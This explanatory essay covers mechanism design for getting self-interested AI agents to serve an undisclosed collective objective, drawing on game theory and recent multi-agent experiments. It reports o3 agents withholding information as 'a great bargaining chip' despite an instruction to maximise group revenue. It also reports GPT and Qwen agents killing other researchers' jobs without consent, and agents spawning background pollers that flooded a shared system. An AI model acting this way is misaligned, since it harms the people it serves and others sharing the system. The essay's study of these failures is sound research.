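# Getting self-interested AI agents to pursue a collective objective they are not told about

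## The problem and the terms needed to follow it

A multi-agent system is a set of decision-makers, such as programs, robots or people, that act in a shared environment, so that what each achieves depends partly on what the others do. Often someone has a goal for the whole system that none of its members shares. A space agency may want a group of rovers to collect as much scientific data as possible, while each rover pursues whatever its own software rewards. A laboratory may want its computing budget to go to the most important jobs, while each researcher's AI assistant promotes that researcher's jobs. Getting a good collective result from such agents is an old problem in game theory, the mathematical study of decisions that affect one another. It is also the central problem of mechanism design, the branch of economics that starts with a desired outcome and looks for rules that would produce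 it. Machine learning researchers took up the problem once the agents were programs that learn, and it now arises with agents built on large language models.

Each agent i picks an action, and these actions together form the joint action a. A designer scores the joint action with a number W(a), but nobody tells the agents what W is. Agent i tries to maximize a different number, u_i(a). The designer has to arrange whatever it controls so that agents who each pursue their own u_i arrive at a joint action where W is high.

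The designer is whoever holds the collective objective and can set something the agents respond to, such as their rewards, the rules or their training, but cannot choose their actions for them. In AI systems, the designer may be the human who builds the system or a higher-level agent that writes the coordination rules for the others, according to *Multi-Agent Systems Should be Treated as Principal-Agent Problems* (2026).

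An agent's private utility, u_i, is the quantity it tries to maximise, and calling the agent self-interested means only that it does this. An assistant devoted to its user is self-interested in this sense if it gives no weight to other agents' users. For a reinforcement learner, a program that adjusts its behaviour to collect more of a numerical reward, the private utility is the total reward. A language-model agent's behaviour comes partly from a prompt and partly from training, so "it maximises u_i" is an approximation that may fit badly.

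The group total, W, is the designer's score for the agents' combined behaviour. In the approach that *Welfarist Control Design* (2026) describes, the designer evaluates how well each agent fares under each possible outcome and ranks the outcomes by those evaluations, most commonly by adding up the agents' utilities. But W need not measure how the agents fare. *An Introduction to Collective Intelligence* (Wolpert and Tumer, 1999) gives the example of an economy that an outsider scores by its average gross domestic product while the people in it pursue their own goals.

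A Nash equilibrium is a joint action from which no agent can gain by changing only its own action. Formally, a is an equilibrium if u_i(a) ≥ u_i(a′) for every agent i and every joint action a′ that differs from a only in agent i's choice. This condition does not involve W, so an equilibrium need not be good for the designer.

The definition also does not guarantee that the agents will reach an equilibrium. *When Is a Game a Markov Decision Process?* (Garrido-Merchán, 2026) calls Nash equilibrium a good test of whether a set of choices is consistent but a bad target for learning algorithms to converge to. In some games, no fixed choice of actions is an equilibrium. For example, if one player wants two coins to match and the other wants them to differ, one of them always wants to turn a coin over, so the only equilibrium has both players choosing at random. A guarantee about W at equilibrium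 therefore protects the designer only if the agents reach one.

### Two robots and two sites

Two survey robots must each choose a site, A or B. Surveying site A is worth 14 to the designer, and surveying site B is worth 6. Each site counts only once, even if both robots survey it, so the best possible total is 20, with one robot at each site. Suppose the designer credits each robot with the full value of the site it visits.

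| Robot 1 | Robot 2 | Group total W | Credit to robot 1 | Credit to robot 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | A | 14 | 14 | 14 |
| A | B | 20 | 14 | 6 |
| B | A | 20 | 6 | 14 |
| B | B | 6 | 6 | 6 |

Site A pays a robot 14 and site B pays it 6, whatever the other robot does. Both go to A, and the group gets 14 of a possible 20. A robot that then moved to B would raise the group total by 6 and cut its own credit by 8, so it stays. If the robots start out at different sites, the one at B gains 8 by joining the other at A, and the group loses 6. Both robots at A is therefore the only equilibrium. Game theorists call the group total at the worst equilibrium, divided by the best attainable total, the price of anarchy. Here it is 14/20, or 0.7, and a value of 1 would mean that nothing is lost. (Some authors turn the fraction upside down.)

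The credits add up to 28 when both robots are at A and only 20 when they split, because the credit rule counts the same survey twice. A designer who judged the system by the robots' total credit would mistake the wasteful outcome for the best one.

The example is a small case of weighted coverage, in which W is the total value of the sites that at least one agent covers. *Toward Understanding the Value of Anarchy* (Wesley and Brown, 2026) uses the same scoring rule in simulations with up to six agents and nine sites. A similar failure appears in *Evolutionary Reinforcement Learning for Sample-Efficient Multiagent Coordination* (2019), where two rovers must together observe two points, and each earns more reward the closer it is to its nearest point. One rover has enough fuel to reach either point, but its partner can reach only the point nearer to the first rover. If the first rover also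 goes to that point, the other point goes unobserved.

The designer needs to credit the robots with something else. In 1999, Wolpert and Tumer asked which reward functions would give the whole system a high score, assuming the learning agents succeed in earning high rewards. They called this an inverse problem because the sciences that study natural collectives usually reason forwards, from given local behaviour to its global result. They proposed a form of difference utility, which credits an agent with the difference it makes to the total.

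### What "not told" can mean

W may be missing from the agents' instructions. *Worse Together* (Paliskara, Namchittai and Lampinen, 2026) tests such a case with 4 to 16 researchers, who each give a queue of jobs to their own AI agent. The agents share one overnight budget that is too small for all the jobs. Each agent starts with its own researcher's request and no shared goal, while the experimenters score the total value of the work completed. Teams of Claude Opus 5 agents that could message one another reached 30% of the best achievable value, compared with 64% for a single agent serving all the researchers. This comparison doesn't isolate the effect of leaving W out of the instructions, because the single agent also saw every request at once.

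An agent's instructions may also state W even though its utility is something else. In *More Capable, Less Cooperative?*, Yadav, Black and Sourbut (2026) told ten agents to maximise the revenue of the whole system, but each agent's own payoff came only from the tasks it submitted itself. Finishing a task required pieces of information that other agents held, and sending a piece neither raised nor lowered the sender's payoff. Groups of agents running OpenAI's o3, a 2025 model, completed 17% as many tasks as a simple cooperative script. When the experimenters automated the requests, so that the agents only had to answer them and hand in finished work, the groups completed 15% as many tasks as the script. Yadav and colleagues call the mismatch between the stated goal and the individual payoff the instruction-utility gap.

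Conversely, a reinforcement learner that receives W as its reward maximises the group total even though nobody has described it in words. Giving every agent W as its reward is a shared-total design, which game theorists call a team game or common-payoff game.

Finally, an agent may be unable to calculate W. A robot at site A that cannot see its partner cannot tell whether the total is 14 or 20, even if it knows the scoring rule. Wesley and Brown model this by having each agent assume that any agent it cannot see is doing nothing. If neither robot can see the other and both try to raise W, each calculates that going to A would add 14 and going to B would add 6, so both go to A. The total is 14, as it was under the bad credit rule, because the robots now have the right goal but too little information.

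An objective W is undisclosed, in the strict sense, if it is neither stated in the agents' instructions nor given to them as their utility, even if they could work it out. A capable language model might well guess from context what its designer wants, but a correct guess does not by itself make the designer's score the agent's goal.

### Reasons to leave the goal unstated

In some systems the designer could simply tell the agents the collective objective, W, but in others the agents could not use the information. Paccagnan, Chandan and Marden (2018), in *Utility Design for Distributed Resource Allocation*, study agents that know only about the resources they themselves could select, because distance, privacy and scale rule out central communication. Even with full information, finding the joint action that maximises W is computationally intractable in their problems. The designer also has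 to commit to a reward rule before knowing how many agents and resources there will be or which options each agent will have. Paccagnan and colleagues also prove that agents with well-chosen local utilities can have better worst-case guarantees than agents that pursue W itself.

A different kind of obstacle arises when the agents belong to different people. *Multi-Objective Multi-Agent Decision Making* (Rădulescu, Mannion and colleagues, 2019) gives the example of friends who each send an agent to decide where the group will go on holiday. The friends agree on what matters (the cost, the beach, the sun and the museums) and will all get the same trip, but they weigh those things differently. An outside observer might want the fairest choice, but no friend has asked an agent to pursue fairness, and the observer cannot change the agents' instructions.

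For learning agents, there is also a statistical reason. Wolpert and Tumer argue that if every agent's reward is the group total, the effect of one agent's action is lost among the effects of everyone else's. Suppose a hundred robots are all trying things out, and each one's trials move the total up or down by about 6, independently of the rest. The other ninety-nine together then move it by about 60 in a typical round (6 times the square root of 99), so a robot that does something useful will often see the total fall. A total that rarely changes is also hard to learn from. In the rover task of *Evolutionary Reinforcement Learning for Sample-Efficient Multiagent Coordination*, a learner that received only the team reward failed to learn anything meaningful because the reward arrived so seldom.

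Telling agents the collective objective W may also not help. For an agent that maximises u_i, knowing W is useful only if its own utility depends on it. If we explain the full scoring rule to the two robots but leave their credits unchanged, site A still gives 14 credits. Language models are a less clear case, because part of what they pursue is what the prompt asks for. The o3 result shows only that a plain instruction does not always work.

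### Who writes the utilities

The designer's options depend heavily on where the private utilities come from. A designer who builds the agents can choose each u_i freely. Wolpert and Tumer contrast this with antitrust regulators, who have to add penalties to goals that companies already have. The designer also doesn't need auctions or similar devices to get agents to reveal their preferences honestly, because it wrote those preferences. For the two robots, the remedy is to replace the credit rule.

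Now suppose the robots belong to two companies, and each company has a customer who pays 14 for a survey of site A and 6 for a survey of site B. The table of payoffs is the same, but the designer can no longer edit it. The designer can still add taxes or subsidies to the payoffs, which economists call transfers. In *Incentive Mechanisms for Welfare Maximization Under Individual Rationality in Noncooperative Dynamical Systems* (2026), a regulator cannot control the agents' actions, but it observes them and sets a tax or subsidy for each agent. The designer may also be able to change the rules, for instance by letting only one robot into each site. If it can't use transfers or change the rules, it may still control what the agents know. In *Robust Information Design for Multi-Agent Systems with Complementarities* (2026), the designer can only send signals, which change the agents' beliefs about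 their situation.

When agents bring their own utilities instead of being purpose-built, the designer may not know what those utilities are. *Multi-Agent Systems Should be Treated as Principal-Agent Problems* defines an agent's payoff as its own utility plus a transfer, where the utility depends on a "type" that only the agent knows. For example, a tax that moves one robot to site B if its customer pays 14 for site A will fail if the customer secretly pays 30.

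Language-model agents do not fall neatly on either side. A company that runs ten copies of a model for its own purposes writes all ten prompts, but the copies also retain any dispositions they acquired in training. A platform where strangers' assistants meet does not write their prompts, but it controls the procedure by which they act. One of the remedies that helped in experiments by Paliskara and colleagues was a procedural check that required an agent to read its peers' messages before committing to an action.

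## How individual maximisers lower the group total

The two robots went wrong partly because the credit rule counted one survey twice. But self-interested agents can also miss the group total when W is simply the sum of their utilities. Suppose agent i switches from one action to another while everyone else stays put. The total then changes by

ΔW = Δu_i + Σ_{j≠i} Δu_j,

which is the agent's own gain plus the gains and losses of all the others. A self-interested agent switches whenever Δu_i is positive. The effect on the others, which economists call an externality, plays no part in its decision. So an agent will take 1 for itself at a cost of 3 to the rest of the group, and it will refuse to give up 1 to bring them 3.

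Ignored externalities explain free-riding and congestion, but a group can also get stuck at a low total when its members want exactly the same thing.

### Free-riding

Four agents hold 10 tokens each. An agent can keep its tokens, which are worth 1 each, or put them into a common pool. The rules multiply the pool by 1.6 and divide the result equally among all four, whether or not they contributed. A contributed token becomes 1.6, of which 0.4 returns to the giver. The giver loses 0.6, the other three gain 1.2 between them, and the group gains 0.6.

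If everyone contributes everything, the pool grows from 40 to 64 and each agent gets 16. But if one agent keeps its tokens while the other three contribute, it gets 22 (its own 10 plus a 12-token share of the pool) and the contributors get 12 each. Keeping is the better choice whatever the others do, so in the only equilibrium everyone keeps everything and gets 10. No agent can get the group to 16 each on its own. The group total is therefore 40 instead of 64, a price of anarchy of 0.625.

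Economists call this a public goods game. It is a social dilemma only if the multiplier lies between 1 and the number of agents, here 4. Below 1, contributing lowers the group total. Above 4, a contributed token returns more than 1 to its giver, so self-interest is enough to make agents contribute. Larger groups make the problem worse. With a hundred agents and the same multiplier, a contributed token still adds 0.6 to the total but returns only 0.016 to its giver.

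A shared resource that regrows is a less clear case, because an agent that takes too much today leaves less for itself tomorrow. In *Draining the Energy Commons*, Bracale Syrnikov, Pierucci and colleagues (2026) put four copies of a language model in charge of four electricity users with a shared reserve. Each user fell 2.75 kWh short per round, or 11 kWh for the group, and could either draw on the reserve or switch off some of its demand. The reserve regrew fastest when half full. The agents could not communicate. The prompt told each one to keep its own supply going and warned that heavy use could reduce future capacity for everyone, but did not ask the agents to protect the reserve.

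The experimenters varied how fast the reserve could refill. When it could replace at least 11 kWh per round, groups of GPT-5.4-mini, Gemini-3.1-flash-lite and Grok-4.3 all kept it at or very near half full. When it could replace at most 9.17 kWh, they nearly emptied it in 29 of 30 runs, typically between rounds 14 and 20 of 24. They drew over 90% of their fallback grid power in the second half of the run.

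Self-interest alone does not explain this result. Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues calculated what self-interested optimisers would do with the same reserve. If each optimiser values next round's service at 95% of this round's, the group preserves the reserve, but at 90% it drains the reserve about as badly as the language models did. The models damaged their own later supply, the one thing the prompt told them to protect. They could have done so because they planned poorly, misunderstood how the reserve regrows or failed to coordinate, and the experiment cannot distinguish between these causes. More reasoning effort greatly reduced the depletion for Gemini but not for the other two models. The comparison with the optimisers is imperfect because they plan for an endless future, while the models faced 24 rounds without knowing which would be the last.

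### Congestion

*Routing Games* (Roughgarden, 2007) introduces its subject with an example from the economist Arthur Pigou, in which a large number of drivers must choose between two roads. The wide road always takes one hour. The narrow road takes x hours, where x is the fraction of drivers who use it. The narrow road never takes more than an hour, so no driver can gain by leaving it. At equilibrium, everyone takes the narrow road and travels for an hour.

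If a planner could send a fraction x of the drivers down the narrow road and the rest down the wide one, the average cost would be

C(x) = x·x + (1 − x)·1 = x² − x + 1.

The derivative, 2x − 1, is zero at x = 1/2, where the average travel time is 3/4. Half the drivers then take 1/2 on the narrow road and the other half take 1 on the wide road, so nobody is worse off than at equilibrium. But this split is not stable, since anyone on the wide road would rather switch to the narrow one.

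For costs, the price of anarchy is the best attainable cost divided by the cost of the worst equilibrium, so that 1 still means no loss. In Pigou's example it is 3/4. (Roughgarden writes it as 4/3.)

The total delay on the narrow road is x², so a little extra traffic raises it at the rate 2x. Half of that is the newcomer's own delay, and the other half is the delay the newcomer causes to drivers already there. Roughgarden and Tardos (2001), in *How Bad is Selfish Routing?*, show that selfish traffic differs from the best traffic essentially only because drivers ignore the second half. If drivers bore the full 2x, for instance through a toll, they would split evenly between the roads.

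However, externalities lower the group total only when taking them into account would change somebody's choice. If every road's travel time is proportional to its traffic, with no fixed part, then a driver's own travel time plus the delay they add to others is exactly twice their own travel time on every road. Drivers therefore rank the routes just as a planner would, and selfish traffic is already optimal.

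Roughgarden and Tardos proved that 3/4 is the lowest possible ratio of the best total travel time to the equilibrium total in any network where each road's travel time has the linear form ax + b, with x the traffic on the road. Let C be the total travel time at equilibrium, and halve the traffic on every road. On a road that carried f, an extra driver now adds 2a(f/2) + b = af + b to the total, which equals each driver's travel time on that road at equilibrium. Drivers at equilibrium were already on the routes that minimise this quantity, so the halved traffic is the best way to route half the drivers. Its total is at least C/4, because a(f/2)² + b(f/2) is at least a quarter of af² + bf. Now add the other half of the drivers in the best possible way. The time an extra driver adds never falls as traffic grows, so these drivers add at least C/2, the total travel time of half the drivers at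 equilibrium. The best total for all the drivers is therefore at least C/4 + C/2 = 3C/4.

The guarantee depends on travel times being linear in traffic. If the travel time on the narrow road is x¹⁰ instead of x, everyone still takes it and has a travel time of 1, but keeping about a fifth of the drivers off it would cut the average to about 0.28. As the power increases, the price of anarchy falls towards 0. Roughgarden and Tardos give a weaker guarantee for any travel times that rise continuously with traffic: the total travel time under selfish routing is never more than under the best routing of twice as much traffic. The 3/4 bound also requires each driver to be a negligible part of the traffic. With a finite number of drivers who carry equal loads, the bound drops to 2/5. *Lecture 15—Price of Anarchy* (Sakos, 2025) shows that neither bound can be improved.

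Giving selfish agents more options can make all of them worse off, an effect known as Braess's paradox. Suppose two routes lead to the same destination. Each has one road with a fixed delay of 1 and one whose delay is x, the fraction of drivers using it, but the routes have them in opposite orders. Drivers split evenly, and each is delayed by 3/2. If a new link with no delay joins the midpoints, drivers can take both variable roads. This path is never slower than the others, so everyone takes it, and each driver's delay rises to 2. *Collective Intelligence, Data Routing and Braess' Paradox* (Wolpert and Tumer, 2002) gives a version in which a new road cuts a lone traveller's delay from 61 to 31 but raises the delay for six travellers from 83 each to 92 each. A designer who tested the new road with one agent at a time would miss the harm.

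Wolpert and Tumer studied data networks, where a router that sends each packet by the path quickest for that packet ignores the delay this causes to other routers' packets. Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026) describes a simpler case of congestion, among language-model agents managing job queues on a system with limited bandwidth. With no other way to coordinate, the agents set up background programs that polled the system 30 times a second to get their jobs through. In one run they made 2.4 million job requests, of which the system accepted 117.

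Anthropic treats this as a failure of conformity, in which copies of a model facing the same situation all make the same bad choice. But incentives probably encouraged that choice too. An extra request has almost no downside for the agent that sends it but uses bandwidth that every agent needs, and an agent that polled less often would risk losing its turn to those that polled more. Anthropic does not give the number of agents or the number of jobs that a more restrained group could have completed, so we cannot tell from this run how much the excess requests reduced the group's total.

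### Coordination failure

Two agents must each choose a file format for their shared work, and they can work together only if they choose the same one. The new format is better.

| Agent 1 | Agent 2 | u_1 | u_2 | W |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| New | New | 10 | 10 | 20 |
| New | Old | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Old | New | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Old | Old | 6 | 6 | 12 |

If both agents use the new format, neither gains by switching alone, and the same is true if both use the old one. These two equilibria have group totals of 20 and 12, so the price of anarchy is 0.6. An agent that keeps the old format isn't ignoring a benefit to the other, because switching alone would lower each agent's payoff by 6. Rewarding each agent with the group total wouldn't help, because a lone switch would lower that total from 12 to 0. Such a reward makes the best outcome an equilibrium, but it doesn't guarantee that the agents will reach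 it.

Roughgarden has a traffic example with a larger gap. Four drivers want to travel between three towns, one each from u to v, u to w, v to w and w to v. Roads back to u cause no delay. On every other road, each driver's delay equals the number of drivers on it. If all four go direct, each has a road to itself and the total delay is 4. If all four detour through the third town, the total is 10, and that is an equilibrium too. The driver from u to v, for example, has a delay of 3 on the detour, and would also have a delay of 3 on the direct road, which already carries two other drivers. No single switch would lower the total, so even a driver who cared only about the group would have no reason to move.

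In both examples the best outcome is an equilibrium. The price of anarchy is low because it is based on the worst equilibrium the agents might settle into. A designer who could get the agents to expect the better equilibrium would not need to change their utilities.

### Indifference

Sometimes others need an agent to take an action that doesn't affect its own utility. Suppose each of two agents holds a piece of information worth 10 to the other, and sending it doesn't change the sender's utility. The total is 20 if both send, 10 if one sends, and 0 if neither does. All of these are equilibria, because neither agent can gain by changing its own action. The worst equilibrium yields 0 out of a possible 20, so the price of anarchy is 0.

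Self-interest gives an agent no reason to help or refuse here, so its choice will depend on something outside its utility, such as a habit from training or the wording of a prompt. The o3 agents that Yadav and colleagues tested were in roughly this position when they left other agents' requests unanswered.

If an agent is indifferent to sending a message, a reward of any size makes sending it the agent's best choice, whereas in the public goods game the reward would have to exceed 0.6 per token. But if composing the message uses even a little of the sender's time or computing budget, the sender has a reason to withhold it, and the two agents are in a social dilemma.

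### Alignment and capability

When agents act for different people, a low group total may have several causes at once. *Cooperation and Control in Delegation Games* (Sourbut, Hammond and Wood) separates these causes in a model where each person, or principal, delegates all decisions to one agent. In its running example, two self-driving cars each choose between a motorway, worth 6, and a coast road, worth 2. If both pick the same road, each loses 3 on the motorway or 2 on the coast road. Both cars therefore take the motorway and get 3 each, although they would average 4 if they split up.

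The model has four measures, each of which runs up to 1 for perfect.

| Measure | What it captures | A failure in the car example |
|---|---|---|
| Individual alignment | How closely an agent's preferences match those of its own principal | A car takes the motorway although its passenger wants the sea view |
| Individual capability | How near an agent comes to its best response to the others | A car miscalculates and takes the worse road for its own goal |
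| Collective alignment | How similar the agents' preferences are to one another | Each car wants the motorway to itself, so they cannot both get 6 |
| Collective capability | How far the group gets from its worst equilibrium towards its best attainable result | Both cars take the motorway and average 3 instead of 4 |

The four measures are independent, so fixing any three does not restrict the value of the fourth. Perfect control of each agent therefore doesn't guarantee a good outcome. Sourbut and colleagues construct a two-player game in which both agents share their principals' preferences exactly and play perfectly, yet the only equilibrium is about as bad for the principals as the payoffs allow. Adding near-perfect collective alignment doesn't guarantee a good outcome either. In another family of games, the agents' preferences become more and more alike as the number of available actions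 grows, while the loss at the only equilibrium approaches the whole range of possible welfare.

They also prove an upper limit on the principals' loss. If every agent matches its principal perfectly and measures utility on the same scale, the limit on the average loss is

(w₀ − w_ε) + (1 − CC)(w* − w₀).

Here w* is the best attainable average, w₀ is the average at the worst equilibrium, w_ε is the worst average when agents respond only approximately well, and CC is collective capability. If the two cars make no individual mistakes and split up every other day, they average 3.5. Their collective capability is then ½, and the formula allows a loss of ½ × (4 − 3) = 0.5. Individual misalignment and differences of scale each add a further term. If one agent expresses its principal's wishes in much larger numbers than the others, a group that maximises the agents' total will favour that principal.

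The first bracket, which covers individual mistakes, can be large even when the error rate is small. For any error rate above zero, there is a game in which perfect players all get their ideal result but players with that error rate can end up with almost the worst.

The formula is more useful for classifying losses than for explaining them. Sourbut and colleagues define collective capability by the welfare that a group achieves, so we should expect groups with more of it to do better. The measure does not distinguish between welfare achieved through messages, contracts or habit.

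### One agent per user, or one agent for all

The same distinctions help with the experiments of Paliskara and colleagues, in which the shared overnight budget was one of four settings. In the others, programmers' agents compete to merge code changes before a release, patients' agents seek urgent appointments at a fully booked clinic, and personal assistants arrange a group order or booking. Across 77 scenarios and up to five models, the experimenters compared a single coordinator that served every user with a team in which each user had a separate agent. These are the scores for Claude Opus 5 and Claude Sonnet 5, with team members able to message one another:

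| Setting and score | Coordinator (Opus 5 / Sonnet 5) | Team (Opus 5 / Sonnet 5) |
|---|---|---|
| Computing budget: share of best achievable value | 64% / 32% | 30% / 12% |
| Code merging: share of best achievable value | 92% / 93% | 81% / 78% |
| Clinic: urgent patient booked in time and displaced patient rebooked | 84% / 74% | 71% / 65% |

In the personal-assistant setting, one user in each group made a particular request, such as ordering only a side dish. Coordinators honoured it about twice as often as teams did.

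Much of the loss in these gaps does not look like the price of anarchy, the loss that results when agents successfully pursue their own interests. When teams sharing the computing budget grew from four agents to sixteen, the share of agents that ever acted fell from 82% to 25% for GPT-5.6-sol and from 66% to 10% for Sonnet 5. An agent that never acts does not help its own researcher either. Among the personal assistants, the agent that placed the final order had almost always been sent the special request, but in a third to a half of cases the message had not entered its context by the time it ordered.

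The clinic results help separate missing information from other causes of the team's deficit. In half the scenarios, the facts that made a patient's case urgent arrived in pieces over several calls. In the other half, the patient gave them all in one call, and the deficit shrank to about four percentage points or less for three of the five models. But for Opus 5 it stayed at 12 points, and its agents often booked the patient for a later day instead of moving a routine appointment. The experimenters then told every agent to insist on a same-day visit, act on information from other callers and book before ending the call. The Opus 5 team's success rate rose from 71% to 95%, well above the coordinator's. Each patient still had a separate agent, so separate loyalties cannot have caused most of the Opus 5 team's deficit.

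GPT and Qwen agents also killed or shrank other researchers' jobs without consent about four to seven times per run, while Opus 5 agents never did. Runs with this interference usually scored higher than runs of the same scenario without it. The score counts only the value of finished work, so a designer who also cares how users treat one another would need a different W.

Most clearly, the teams lacked someone to set priorities for the group. In the code-merging setting, teams merged the more valuable of two changes first only 19% to 49% of the time, compared with at least 97% for the coordinator. Paliskara and colleagues then gave every agent the release manager's priority order and added a lead agent that dropped the last change on the list. Across five runs per scenario, these teams reached 97% of the best achievable value, and Opus 5 agents did about as well with the priority order alone.

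## What changes when the agents are told the goal

The code-merging agents did better once each of them had the release manager's priority order, but telling an agent what W is does not give it a reason to act on W for its own sake if it maximises only u_i. Being told W can change an agent's action only by breaking a tie or by changing what the agent expects others to do, what it believes about its own payoffs, or what it wants.

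### Four ways an announcement can matter

Suppose an agent has a spare hour of computing time, which it can give to either of two colleagues without losing anything itself. One colleague's job would add 8 to the group total, W, and the other's would add 2. An agent that doesn't know W has no basis for choosing, and a random choice adds 5 on average. An agent that knows W can pick the job worth 8, but self-interest gives it no reason to, so the designer is relying on at least a slight wish to help.

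Telling agents the goal can work even if they don't care about it, when there are several equilibria and the agents only need to know which one to expect. Say two agents must choose between message channels X and Y, and each earns 5 if they choose the same channel and nothing otherwise. An auditor can read channel Y, which is worth 4 to the designer and nothing to the agents, so the group total is 10 if both choose X and 14 if both choose Y. If the designer announces this to both agents, and each expects the other to act on it, choosing Y is in each agent's own interest. Telling only one agent wouldn't work, because that agent would have no reason to expect the other to choose Y.

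Telling the agents W can also rule out some equilibria but leave several others. Huynh, Pham and colleagues (2026), in *Cooperation Without Adaptation*, study a game in which six players start with 40 units each and pay into a shared pool over ten rounds. If the pool ends up below 120, a catastrophe destroys everyone's remaining savings with probability p. When p is 0.9, players keep an expected 4 units each if nobody pays, and 20 each if everyone pays 20. Both outcomes are equilibria, because one player cannot fill the pool alone, and a player who stops paying when the others are relying on it drops from 20 to an expected 4. Announcing W rules out paying nothing. But every way of sharing out the 120 gives the same group total, and Huynh and colleagues prove that any of them is an equilibrium if nobody pays more than 36, so the agents still have to work out who pays what.

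Announcing the goal can also change what an agent expects to earn. Suppose an agent earns 10 by running a job on a fast server and 6 by running it on a slow one. The designer announces that it wants the fast server kept free, and the agent might infer that the designer will charge 8 for using it. If the agent thinks the probability of a charge is q, it expects to earn 10 − 8q on the fast server, which is less than 6 when q is above one half. It then switches to the slow server, even though it doesn't care about W. If the designer never charges anyone, the agent will probably stop expecting a charge and switch back.

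Finally, the announcement may change what the agent wants, because some agents follow instructions as well as payoffs. A simple way to model this is to suppose that the agent maximises

(1 − λ)u_i + λW,

where λ is the weight it gives to the announced goal. An agent that can send useful information for free will send it if λ is above zero. In the public goods game, a contribution costs the giver 0.6 and adds 0.6 to the total, so λ must exceed 1/2. When both survey robots are at site A, moving to B costs a robot 8 and adds 6 to the total, so λ must exceed 8/14, or about 0.57. Telling agents the goal should therefore work best when helping is cheap. At λ = 1 the agents have in effect a shared-total design, which carries a weaker worst-case guarantee than some local rewards.

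### Payoffs, roles and stated goals in language models

Language models respond to payoffs when a game is simple and familiar. *Do LLMs Take Care of Their Own?* (2026) tested models on a one-shot prisoner's dilemma, in which each of two players gains by defecting whatever the other does, but both are better off if neither defects than if both do. Every model except the older GPT-4o defected essentially every time.

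The models' behaviour in the catastrophe game of Huynh and colleagues is harder to explain by payoffs. Four of five models paid into the pool even when the probability of a catastrophe was zero. In that case paying costs the player and helps nobody, so neither self-interest nor concern for the group total can explain it. The original prompt said that the group "must" reach the target, but four models still paid after the experimenters replaced such phrases with neutral ones.

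The experimenters then added an opening to the neutral prompt telling each player that only its own final cash mattered. With no risk of catastrophe, Claude Haiku 4.5's average payment fell from 18.0 units to 0.3, Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite's from 19.9 to 1.4 and Qwen3-235B's from 18.1 to 4.8. Grok 4.20 still paid 36.7 of its 40 units, and GPT-5.6 Luna had paid almost nothing to begin with. Stating a goal can therefore change behaviour a lot even when the payoffs stay the same, but it did not make most of the models weigh the risk. At a 10% risk, Haiku and Gemini still paid about 20 units each, although a group that pays nothing keeps an expected 36 per player and a group that pays 20 each keeps only 20. (A very risk-averse player might accept that trade.) Huynh and colleagues never told the models to maximise the group's payoff, so the experiment measures the effect of stating the individual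 goal, u_i, and not the collective goal, W.

A role description can also work like a stated goal. In *When Identity Overrides Incentives*, Manoranjan and Gaikwad (2026) had copies of a small open model play an industrialist, a government, an activist and a citizen, who each made one choice, such as whether to pollute. The prompts varied in whether they described the roles' motives and whether they included a full payoff table. In 12 scenarios, everyone choosing the polluting option was an equilibrium and everyone choosing the green option was not. Agents with role descriptions almost never reached the polluting equilibrium, even when they could see the payoffs. With the payoffs visible and no role descriptions, Qwen2.5-7B reached it in 65% of runs and Qwen2.5-32B in 90%, while Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B never did.

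In the other 41 scenarios, where the green outcome was an equilibrium, Qwen2.5-32B did much worse when it could see the payoffs. Without role descriptions, it reached an equilibrium in 96% of runs with the payoffs hidden and in 17% with them visible. This casts doubt on the conclusion that the Qwen models follow payoffs once nothing distracts them. The agents may have failed to coordinate or misread a table of 16 outcomes. They may also have taken the instruction to act strategically as a cue to choose whatever sounded selfish. All four models are small and more than two years old, and Manoranjan and Gaikwad did not test larger or newer ones.

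### Ten agents with instructions to maximise total revenue

Telling agents the group goal should work most easily in the information-sharing experiment by Yadav and colleagues, since agents lost nothing by helping and every agent's prompt stated the goal. The ten agents, all copies of one model, worked for 20 rounds. Each agent always had two tasks, and each task needed four of the 100 pieces of information held by the group. A public directory listed who held each piece. Agents could request and send as many pieces as they liked, and a sender kept its own copy. Since an agent could request pieces in one round and submit the task in the next, a fully cooperative group could finish 20 tasks every two rounds, or about 200 in all, and the experimenters' cooperative script finished 204.

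Groups of o3 completed only 17% of that number, while groups of the less capable o3-mini completed 50% and groups of Gemini-2.5-Pro completed 79%. Across eight models, scores had almost no correlation with general capability as measured by a public ranking, though eight models are too few to rule out a relationship.

A low score could mean that agents were unwilling to help or that they were bad at the work. To tell these apart, Yadav and colleagues automated one side of the exchange at a time. When requests were automated, a low score suggests that agents withheld pieces. When answers were automated, agents only had to ask for the right pieces and submit finished tasks, so a low score suggests incompetence. They also tried two remedies, a bonus for sharing and a list of steps to follow. The table gives each group's output as a percentage of the script's.

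| Model | Goal stated | Requests automated | Answers automated | Goal and steps | Goal and bonus |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini-2.5-Pro | 79 | 99 | 89 | 81 | 80 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 65 | 91 | 80 | 69 | 62 |
| o3-mini | 50 | 17 | 92 | 63 | 60 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 46 | 70 | 75 | 82 | 67 |
| GPT-5-mini | 39 | 19 | 95 | 77 | 67 |
| Gemini-2.5-Flash | 30 | 86 | 26 | 37 | 33 |
| o3 | 17 | 15 | 95 | 31 | 49 |
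| GPT-4.1-mini | 6 | 30 | 14 | 10 | 7 |

Three OpenAI models (o3, o3-mini and GPT-5-mini) scored above 90% when the system answered information requests on their behalf, and below 20% when it only made requests on their behalf. Yadav and colleagues conclude that these models could do the work but withheld information. The evidence is strongest for o3, because 39% of its private notes mentioned withholding or bargaining. One o3 agent called a piece of information "a great bargaining chip", although the environment had no market. The notes of Gemini-2.5-Pro and Claude Sonnet 4 contained no such language.

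The conclusion is less convincing for o3-mini. Only 0.1% of its notes contained language of this kind, and it did far worse with automated requests than when it had to send its own, a drop that a steady unwillingness to share would not produce. Withholding doesn't explain all of o3's shortfall either, because with automated requests, o3 agents submitted only 43% of the tasks for which they already held every piece.

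The bonus paid a sender $1,000, a tenth of the value of a task, for each piece it shared. It nearly tripled o3's output, from 34 tasks to 100, which is roughly what we would expect from an indifferent agent. But o3 still answered only 69% of requests, and an agent that cared only about its own payoff would have answered all of them.

For the other seven models, the list of steps raised output more than the bonus did. The steps were to request what they needed, send what others asked for, and submit tasks as soon as they could. The list did not change any agent's payoff. Part of the problem for these models seems to have been turning a general goal into particular actions.

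Larger groups produced less relative to the script. When the number of agents rose from 10 to 20, Gemini-2.5-Pro fell from 79% to 73% of the script's output and Claude Sonnet 4 fell from 65% to 51%.

Yadav and colleagues tested eight models, all from 2025. They did not run groups without the stated goal, so their experiment shows that stating the goal was not enough for many of these models, but not how much it helped.

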